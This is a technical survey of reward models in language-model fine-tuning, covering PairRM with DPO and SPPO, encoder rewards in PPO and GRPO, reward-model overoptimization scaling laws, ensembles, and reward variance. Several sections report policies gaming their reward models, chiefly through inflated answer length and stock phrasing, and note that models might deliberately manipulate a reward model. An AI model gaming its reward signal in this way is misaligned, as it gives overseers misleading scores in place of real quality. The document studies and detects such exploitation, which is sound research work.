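The safest solution is to limit the length of the policy's answers so that the prompt and answer together fit within the encoder's input limit, and to give a fixed low score to any answer that is cut off. The developer should measure length in the encoder's tokens, since the policy's tokenizer may produce fewer tokens for the same text. Scoring a long answer in sections and averaging the results is less reliable, because the encoder was trained on complete answers, not fragments, and can't detect a contradiction between two sections it scores separately.

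### From comparisons to DPO pairs

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) documents the joint-pair procedure in detail, with PairRM as the scorer. The policy writes $K=5$ answers to each prompt, and PairRM returns a margin $s(y_i,y_k)$ for each pair, which is positive if it scores $y_i$ higher. Each answer's overall score is the average of its margins,

$$s(y_i)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s(y_i,y_k).$$

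An answer with margins of 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 and −0.1 against the four other answers, and zero against itself, has an average margin of 0.48. The answer with the highest average becomes the winner and the one with the lowest the loser. Unlike a pointwise scorer, PairRM can produce cycles, in which it scores A above B, B above C and C above A, and averaging resolves them.

DPO then trains the policy to widen the gap between winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$:

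$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

At the start, both logarithms are zero, so the loss is 0.69. If they reach +2 and −3 with $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls to 0.47. The trained policy then writes answers to a new set of prompts, and the cycle repeats.

DPO can reduce its loss by making the loser less probable without making the winner more probable. SPPO, the method that the 2024 paper proposes, instead gives each answer its own target:

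$$L=\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\left(\hat P-\tfrac12\right)\right)^2.$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the round, $\hat P$ is the answer's average probability of beating the sampled answers, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the update. The update should raise the probability of an answer with $\hat P=0.8$ and leave it unchanged for one with $\hat P=0.5$. SPPO therefore depends on PairRM's probabilities as well as its rankings, so poor calibration could do more harm than in DPO.

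Labelling pairs with PairRM takes little compute. A round of 20,000 prompts with five answers each produces 200,000 pairs, or 400,000 passes if the model reads each pair in both orders. At 1,000 tokens per pass, that takes about 20 minutes on a GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations a second.

### Policies trained on PairRM's labels

Snorkel, a data-labelling company, used PairRM in 2024 to train Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with three rounds of iterative DPO. The SPPO experiments started from the same model and split the same roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts into the same three parts. *S-SPPO* (2026), a modification of SPPO, also gets its labels from PairRM.

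The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges each policy's answers to 805 prompts against its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Lengths are in characters.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 |
| Snorkel, after three rounds of DPO | 26.4% | 30.2% | 2,736 |
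| SPPO, round 1 | 24.8% | 23.5% | 1,855 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.9% | 27.6% | 2,019 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.5% | 31.0% | 2,163 |
| S-SPPO, round 3 | 30.8% | 35.1% | 2,326 |

A 0.4B encoder provided enough information to improve a 7B policy. Snorkel's model doubled its win rate, but its answers became 63% longer, and controlling for length reduces the gain from 15.5 points to 9.3. SPPO did slightly better with a 29% increase in length, so the training method affects how far a policy exploits length, even with the same encoder. The 2.3-point advantage of S-SPPO over SPPO may be partly chance, since a win rate near 30% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

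Assuming four characters per token, Snorkel's average answer is nearly 700 tokens long, well above LLM-Blender's usual limit of 412, so two such answers fit in the input only if the prompt is short. A policy that learns to write longer answers can therefore make them so long that its reward model no longer receives the endings.

The test conditions also favoured PairRM. UltraFeedback supplied part of its training data and the prompts for these runs, so PairRM was judging answers to familiar prompts. The SPPO experiments also used PairRM to choose the training settings. Iterative DPO raised the scores PairRM gave, but the resulting policies tended to get worse on other benchmarks, which SPPO's did not. On AlpacaEval, using PairRM to choose the best of 16 answers improved the results of every policy tested this way, including those already trained on PairRM's labels.

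### Encoder scores in PPO and GRPO

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 policies of three sizes with PPO, using the data and settings of Fine-Grained RLHF, a 2023 project on answering ambiguous factual questions. Three encoders based on Longformer, which accepts up to 4,096 tokens, scored relevance, factuality and completeness. Training stopped once the KL divergence passed a threshold, and separate encoders judged the final policies. Chen and colleagues deliberately varied the reward models' accuracy as a controlled study and were not trying to train the best policy.

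Li and colleagues used RoBERTa-base as the reward model for GRPO. They trained the encoder on about 7,000 examples to predict human ratings of politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, each from 0 to 1, and averaged the four predictions into one reward. They then froze the encoder and trained policies of 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 6,000 prompts written to provoke unsafe answers, with four answers per prompt and no KL penalty.

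The 7B policy's average reward rose from 0.655 to 0.756, and its safety score from 0.62 to 0.82. However, these scores come from the encoder used to train the policy, so they would also rise if the policy had only learned to exploit the encoder. Better evidence comes from a blind comparison on 100 prompts, in which three annotators preferred the trained policy's answer 72% of the time and the original's 10%. The test was small and covered only one model size, but a margin that wide is hard to attribute to chance.

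They also tried an encoder that predicted only the overall score. The 0.5B policy trained with it reached a safety score of 0.72, compared with 0.70 for the four-score version, but it refused more often than necessary and its meaningfulness score was 0.02 lower. With one run each, these differences are too small to show which encoder is better. Separate scores do let a developer notice when safety is rising while usefulness falls.

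Pappone and colleagues measured similarity to a reference answer, so their scoring model needed no preference data. Explanations of exam questions all resemble each other to some degree. To correct for this, they subtracted the similarity to an average explanation and rescaled the result:

$$R=4\left[\cos(v_{\text{answer}},v_{\text{tutor}})-\cos(v_{\text{answer}},v_{\text{average}})\right],$$

where each $v$ is the model's vector for a text, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If the similarities are 0.85 and 0.65, the reward is 0.8. Three rule-based rewards, for the correct final answer, the required tags and a reasoning section, were added to it. The GRPO run took 1,000 steps with six answers per prompt and $\beta=0.05$.

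The judge models rated this policy, trained on the similarity reward, at 1554, compared with 1507 for one trained on word overlap with the tutor's text and 1467 for the starting model. In a separate test, it got about 58% of reasoning questions right, up from 46.5% for the starting model, but the policy trained on word overlap and the one trained on a judge's scores did equally well. The similarity reward therefore seems to have an advantage over those two rewards in the quality of explanations, but not in the accuracy of answers.

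| Project | Scoring model | What it scores | Training method | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel and SPPO | PairRM | preference between two answers | iterative DPO, SPPO | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Chen and colleagues | Longformer | relevance, factuality, completeness | PPO | other encoders |
| Li and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | four quality ratings | GRPO | three annotators |
| Pappone and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | similarity to a tutor's explanation | GRPO | three judge models |

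Neither GRPO run used an encoder trained on preference pairs. PrefBERT, the ModernBERT mentioned earlier, isn't such an encoder either, because it predicts ratings and needs a reference answer. The PairRM runs are the best evidence here that an encoder's preference predictions can train a chat policy.

### Measuring overoptimization with a gold evaluator

Detecting overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of the answers at every stage of training, and collecting that many human labels would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a gold evaluator, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these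 pairs and kept the rest for testing.

They then optimized a 1.2B policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold evaluator. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which the proxy scored at 0.23 and the gold evaluator at 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy gave it 0.90, but the gold evaluator gave it −0.34. With more candidates to choose from, the search had found an answer that the proxy misjudged. (Single prompts are erratic. Best-of-30,000 found an answer about potholes that both models scored highly.)

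### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured optimization by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. On average, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

for best-of-n, and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly it wears off. They are different numbers in the two formulas, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Both curves start from a gold score of zero, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold score.

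For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of candidates:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For best-of-16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84, so $d$ is about 1.35. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold score is 1.35 × (1 − 0.27) = 0.99. The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2.5$, where the score is $\alpha^2/4\beta=1.25$. Reaching that point takes about 1,400 candidates.

A less robust reward model might have the same $\alpha$ but $\beta=0.35$. The score then peaks at only 0.71, when $d=1.43$, or about 20 candidates. The table compares the two models at several values of $n$, using illustrative constants for both.

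| Candidates | KL | $d$ | Gold score, $\beta=0.2$ | Gold score, $\beta=0.35$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 1.22 | −0.01 |

The two reward models are almost equally useful for choosing among four candidates, but with 10,000 candidates the weaker one does no better than picking an answer at random. A developer who only needs best-of-4 can therefore accept a less robust encoder than a developer who plans a long training run.

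The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, which is very sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.25$, the peak is at $d=2.7$, or a KL divergence of 7.4, and the gold score is 0.68. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.20 moves the peak to a divergence of 20 and raises the score to 0.90. (The formula gives an infinite slope at $d=0$, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold for very small changes.)

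The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to 1,000 candidates and then correctly predicted results up to 60,000, which makes it more credible than a curve fitted afterwards. However, PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that works for one method doesn't transfer to the other.

DPO has no explicit score to plot, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise and fall in its performance.

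### How the coefficients change with reward-model size

In both curves, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so larger reward models tolerated more optimization. For PPO, $\alpha$ was almost the same at every size, so size hardly affected the early gain and mainly delayed the decline. For best-of-n, $\alpha$ also changed with size, roughly logarithmically.

DeBERTa-v3-large has 304 million non-embedding parameters, which puts it about two-thirds of the way from the smallest proxy reward model to the largest on a logarithmic scale. But all the proxies were GPT-3-style decoders, so an encoder of that size could have quite different coefficients. A developer can estimate them without training a policy by scoring a few thousand answers per prompt with both the encoder and a strong judge, then fitting the best-of-n curve.

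Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization because it started from a higher gold score, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence and exploited the proxy by about the same amount. This is mildly encouraging for anyone pairing a 0.4B encoder with a much larger policy. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

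### Why the true score falls

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores is selection on noise. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. When the policy's answers gain one point on the proxy, the expected gain in true quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. This explains why the proxy overstates progress, but it can't explain a decline, because the real gain still increases as the proxy's gain does.

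Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any the labelers compared. At that length, adding more text no longer tends to improve the answer. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT, where optimized policies gave very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

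### Warning signs

Average answer length is the easiest thing to monitor. After an increase like Snorkel's 63%, the developer should read a sample of the longer answers to check whether the extra text adds anything, since some of it may be useful.

A second sign is repeated phrasing. If half the answers now open with the same sympathetic sentence, the policy has probably learned words that the encoder rewards regardless of the prompt. A few lines of code can compute the share of answers that begin with the most common five-word opening.

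The most direct sign that the policy is exploiting the encoder's errors is that the encoder's score keeps rising while a separate judge's score falls. At regular intervals, the policy can answer 200 held-out prompts, and a large generative judge can compare each answer with the reference policy's. A drop in win rate from 70% to 60% is about twice the standard error of the difference, so it is worth acting on. The judge should differ from the encoder in backbone and training data, because otherwise it may share the same errors.

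### Stopping early and strengthening the KL penalty

The easiest remedy is to save the policy often and keep the version that the separate judge scored highest. Raising the KL penalty has a similar effect. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, a stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between the two. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

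A KL penalty is still useful when no one is monitoring the run. Its strength should depend on the amount of preference data, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If $M$ comparisons trained the reward model and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, they prove that under simplified assumptions the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

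Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence can't raise this limit, and the policy may exploit the reward model's errors.

Nobody knows $p$ in practice, so the formula can't give an initial value for $K$. It does suggest how to adjust a value that already works. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the logarithm by 2.3 and the matching lower bound by half as much, so increasing $K$ by 1.2 to 2.3 is reasonable. In best-of-n, that means three to ten times as many candidates.

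Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects results, using a 70B gold evaluator and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the 0.6B proxy with best-of-n and clean labels, the highest gold score grew in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2=0.992$), though $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990) and $\sqrt{M}$ much worse (0.803). The results therefore support slow growth but do not establish its exact form. The smallest dataset came from two prompts and the largest from 1,000, so some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts. The study tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

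### Fresh labels

Labelling new pairs from the current policy's answers addresses the cause of the decline, because the reward model then trains on the kind of answers it has to judge. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If the developer divides a run into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\,d\log k.$$

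With $\beta=0.25$ and $d=2.7$, replacing the reward model once, at the halfway point, adds about 0.47 to a gold score of 0.68. This estimate assumes that every reward model has the same coefficients and that the distances add up. It cannot hold if the reward model is replaced a very large number of times.

To get this benefit, people or a stronger judge have to label some of the policy's new answers, and the developer has to retrain the encoder on them, which takes little compute at this size. Running three rounds of iterative DPO is not enough. In the SPPO experiments, the policy wrote new answers in every round, but the same PairRM judged them all.

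The new labels should cover new pairs. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the proxy reward models with a test loss of 0.684, barely below the 0.693 of random guessing. One pass over 8,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.655.

### Ensembles of small reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several encoders and combines the scores. Averaging reduces random errors. A more cautious rule takes the lowest score, or subtracts a penalty when the encoders disagree, so the policy gains little from an answer that only one of them overrates.

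Suppose three encoders score the tornado answer at 0.9, −0.2 and 0.1, and "A sponge" at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 (invented figures). The tornado answer gets the higher score from the first encoder, but "A sponge" has the higher average and the higher minimum. The developer has to normalize each encoder's scores before combining them, because each encoder has its own zero point and spread.

The benefit of averaging several encoders depends on how different their errors are. If the error variance of one encoder equals the variance in true quality, half of any gain in its score is real. Averaging five such encoders raises that share to 83% if their errors are independent, but only to 63% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Encoders that differ only in their random seed probably share many errors, so it helps to vary the backbone and the preference data too. An ensemble trained entirely on UltraFeedback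 would still favour long answers.

In experiments that extended Gao and colleagues' set-up, cautious ensembles reduced overoptimization and improved the final results. This held both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong, which is closer to real preference data.

Encoders suit ensembles because each one needs little compute and memory. Five copies of DeBERTa-v3-large add about 3 GFLOP per token to the GRPO run with an 8B policy, or 4% of the run's operations, compared with 17% for a single 8B reward model. Their weights take about 4.4 GB. A developer can start with two or three copies and compare the resulting policies with a separate judge before training more.

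## When a more accurate reward model does not train a better policy

Training can stall long before overoptimization begins because the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy writes. Preference accuracy can't be used to detect this problem, since it depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are. *Reward variance* is the variance of the reward model's scores over the current policy's answers to a prompt, so it depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

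*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that low reward variance slows training, no matter how accurate the reward model is. The effect is easiest to see in a policy with only four possible answers.

### Four answers and two reward models

Suppose a policy gives four answers with equal probability, and their true values are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Reward model A scores them 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, so it ranks all six pairs correctly. Reward model B scores them 0, 2, 1 and 3, so it ranks five of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%.

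A softmax policy assigns each answer a number called a logit, and the answer's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its logit. One step of gradient ascent changes the logit of answer $i$ by $\eta\,\pi_i(r_i-\bar r)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi_i$ the answer's probability, $r_i$ its score and $\bar r$ the average score. With $\eta=1$, the changes are as follows.

| True value | Score from A | Logit change with A | Score from B | Logit change with B |
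|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.00375 | 0 | −0.375 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.00125 | 2 | +0.125 |
| 2 | 0.02 | +0.00125 | 1 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 0.03 | +0.00375 | 3 | +0.375 |

If $g_i$ is the true value of answer $i$ and $\bar g$ the average true value, a small step raises that average by about

$$\eta\sum_i \pi_i^2\,(g_i-\bar g)(r_i-\bar r).$$

This is 0.003 for A and 0.25 for B, so the less accurate reward model improves the policy 80 times as fast. B's mistake does some damage by making the answer worth 1 more probable and the answer worth 2 less probable. But B moves the policy towards the best answer and away from the worst 100 times as strongly as A does.

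A is the better choice for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. If the policy draws two different answers, returning the higher-scoring one gives an average true value of 2.33 with A and 2.17 with B. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

### The general result

Razin and colleagues show that the time a policy takes to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. When the variance is low, the gradient is small, and the proof shows that its higher derivatives are small too, so training can't quickly speed up later.

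In the example, $V$ is 1.25 for B and 0.000125 for A. This 10,000-fold difference makes the lower bound on training time about 22 times as large for A. For policies with a separate logit for each answer, like the one above, the proof gives a stronger bound of $V^{-1/2}$, which is 100 times as large for A.

They also prove that, for any such starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model trains it arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one trains it fast because it scores one good answer far above all the others. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. Accuracy is still useful, because an accurate reward model is usually harder for a policy to exploit. The proofs also assume exact gradients and extremely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers.

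Reward variance depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another. Suppose a reward model gives one good answer a score of 1 and every other answer −1. If the policy writes the good answer with probability $p$, the variance is $4p(1-p)$, which is 0.75 for $p=0.25$ but only 0.004 for $p=0.001$. Something similar could happen with the panicking speaker. An encoder that scores all warm replies alike and well above blunt ones is useful for a policy that writes both kinds, but it can't improve the policy further once the policy writes only warm replies.

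### Rescaling the scores

If A's scores are multiplied by 100, they become 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the first step raises the average true value by 0.31, more than B's 0.25. GRPO does this kind of rescaling automatically when it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. With that normalization and all four answers in the group, the first step raises the average true value by 0.28 for A and 0.22 for B.

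When $n$ answers are equally likely, the first step raises the average true value by

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\,\rho\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_g,$$

where $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$ are the standard deviations of the scores and the true values, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Normalization removes $\sigma_r$ and leaves $\rho$, which is 1 for A and 0.8 for B. The objection is therefore correct for this example, and the 80-fold difference comes entirely from the units of the scores.

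Even with normalization, accuracy alone isn't enough. A reward model that scores the four answers 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 3 ranks every pair correctly, but its scores have a correlation of 0.78 with the true values. With GRPO, it would improve the policy slightly more slowly than B at the first step. *GOPO* (2026) removes this effect by training on the ranks of the scores instead of their sizes. In a summarization test with a Qwen3-8B policy and a Skywork reward model, it reached GRPO's final validation reward by step 100. At that point, its summaries won 52% of comparisons against the final GRPO policy's, so it reached about the same quality faster.

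A reward model may also separate answers to cooking questions well and answers to medical questions hardly at all. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't correct this imbalance, so a policy trained without normalizing each prompt separately will learn mostly from the cooking questions. GRPO normalizes scores within each prompt, but it can't distinguish a small real difference from noise.

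### Noise in closely spaced scores

Suppose rounding, padding and irrelevant wording add a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every score. B still ranks five of the six pairs correctly, but A's accuracy falls from 100% to about 72%. Normalization then enlarges A's errors along with the real differences between its scores.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting noise in GRPO's gradient. The bound is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so halving the distances between scores quadruples the bound if nothing else changes.

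*Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) reports the same problem in its experiments. GRPO's normalization turned negligible score differences, of about 0.00001, into full-sized advantages. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation trained the model much better. Normalizing over the whole batch worked badly, because the answers to one prompt often all had advantages of the same sign.

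*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a more relevant test, which used a Bradley-Terry reward model. Dropping the division improved the policy's win rates on two chat benchmarks and made its answers more varied. The division made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) gives a reason to keep dividing by the standard deviation. It shows that, for answers that are simply right or wrong, the division adapts the step size to each question. A developer who removes it may therefore need to retune the learning rate. Because an encoder's scores are noisy, it makes sense to try training with and without the division.

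### Razin and colleagues' experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, the 8B decoder that led the original RewardBench, as the gold evaluator. They relabelled UltraFeedback's pairs with it, then used 33,135 prompts to train reward models and 8,284 to train the policy. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a decoder first fine-tuned to follow instructions.

They trained five reward models on answer pairs from different sources: one only on answers written by the policy, one only on UltraFeedback's existing answers, and three on mixtures of the two. For a sixth, artificial reward model, they took the gold evaluator's scores and divided them by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This kept every ranking correct but removed most of the spread in scores on those prompts.

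| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold evaluator | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

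They divided each reward model's scores by the standard deviation of those scores across all prompts, so that all the models are on the same scale. The variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of a model's total score variation that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt.

The policies trained with RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the scores of the other answers to the same prompt (here, just one) and doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. The perfectly accurate reward model with shrunken scores raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, a trained reward model even worked better than the gold evaluator. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and sometimes fell.

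The shrunken model illustrates the theorem fairly, but it is a poor guide to GRPO because GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which would undo the shrinking almost exactly. Among the five trained models, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, so the results can't separate their effects on policy training.

The correlations with the gain in true reward after one epoch also vary a good deal between set-ups. Judging by their values, each was calculated from six reward models.

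| Policy and set-up | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Average of variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold evaluator | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, equal average variance | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

(The accuracy in the last column covers both the policy's and UltraFeedback's answers.)

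Reward variance alone predicts the true gain well only in the Pythia-2.8B experiment. Combining it with accuracy works better in every set-up, but only slightly where the policy was fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. In that set-up, all five trained reward models had similar variances.

The last row shows a test of the objection about rescaling. Razin and colleagues divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average variance, so that all had the same average spread. The correlation with variance, as originally measured, then fell from 0.41 to 0.28. The relationship with the reward model's own score stayed very strong, at 0.94, but that score can also rise further when a reward model has more spread.

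In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying all the scores by a constant didn't change the overall pattern. They suggest that the scaling amplifies the noise in the gradient as much as the signal. Another reason may be that they used Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so largely cancels a constant factor.

### The same reward models with different policies

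A second set of experiments used four published reward models, all decoders, to train six policies. The table gives the gain in true reward, again measured by ArmoRM, with each reward model's RewardBench score in brackets.

| Policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.167 |
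| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

The best reward model varied with the policy, as the theory predicts. But the one with the highest RewardBench score was best for four of the six policies, so accuracy was still a useful guide. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training against it raised its own score the most. Because it was inaccurate, little of that gain carried over to the true reward.

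Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRPO for three of the policies. If those runs also sampled two answers per prompt, as the set-up description suggests, normalization would preserve only which answer scored higher. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, gains ranged from 0.274 to 0.290, with standard deviations of up to 0.029, so the choice of reward model no longer made a measurable difference. The choice still mattered for Pythia-1B, where gains ranged from 0.067 to 0.131.

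How well accuracy predicts the policy's results also depends on the prompts used to measure it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares several versions of preference accuracy, all with labels from a gold reward model. Accuracy on the policy's training prompts predicted the best reward model much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2's prompts, which correlated negatively with the policy's results. Versions that account for how much each ranking error harms training predicted better still. In the four-answer example, misranking two answers that the policy almost never writes would hardly affect training, although ordinary accuracy can count it as much as any other error.

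### Longformer reward models at different stages of training

Chen and colleagues asked the same question with encoders. They saved copies of each Longformer reward model, called checkpoints, at many points in its training and used them in their PPO runs. Accuracy here means the share of correct yes-or-no classifications on a test set.

| Quality scored | Reward-model training steps | Accuracy of the checkpoints | Accuracy of the judge |
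|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

For relevance, factuality and completeness, and at all three sizes of T5, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the most accurate reward models overfitting and the moderately accurate ones giving more suitable rewards. The reward model that trained the best policy gave more varied rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less varied rewards for factuality. Higher reward variance could therefore explain at most two of the three results. The variance was also measured during training, after the policies had diverged, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each reward model's initial variance.

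The main weakness is the judges, each of which was less than a point more accurate than the most accurate checkpoint it evaluated. A judge that gets 30% of relevance labels wrong may not be accurate enough to show which of two good policies is better. If a judge and a moderately accurate checkpoint share some errors, a policy that exploits those errors will also look better than it is.

Chance could also produce this pattern. If a study tests ten checkpoints and accuracy has no effect on the policy, the best result will come from a checkpoint other than the most accurate one 90% of the time. If nine such comparisons were independent, all nine would show this pattern 39% of the time. The listed settings include a single random seed, and the results are plotted as three-dimensional surfaces without error bars, so it is hard to tell a real peak from chance variation.

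The study used one dataset, with 3,853 training examples, and didn't vary the size of the reward model. A half-trained Longformer and a fully trained smaller encoder could have the same accuracy but make quite different errors. The results are a reason to save several checkpoints of an encoder and try more than the most accurate one, but they don't support choosing a smaller encoder or deliberately stopping its training early.

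### The PPO experiment in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 17 decoder reward models, most of them far more accurate than chance. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI built by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on example answers. It averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO. The same model trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

The table groups the reward models by their starting point and preference data. The best-of-16 scores and the PPO scores come from different benchmarks, so they aren't comparable.

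| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from Tulu 8B, data matching the policy's prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Two from Tulu 8B, Skywork data only | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Three deliberately weak ones from Tulu 8B | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

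Accuracy matters at the bottom of the range. The worst reward model, trained on reversed preferences, lowered the policy's average by 16 points. But once a matching reward model scored about 50 on RewardBench 2, higher accuracy made no visible difference to the policy. The best policy scored 60.7, and its reward model scored only 55.6.

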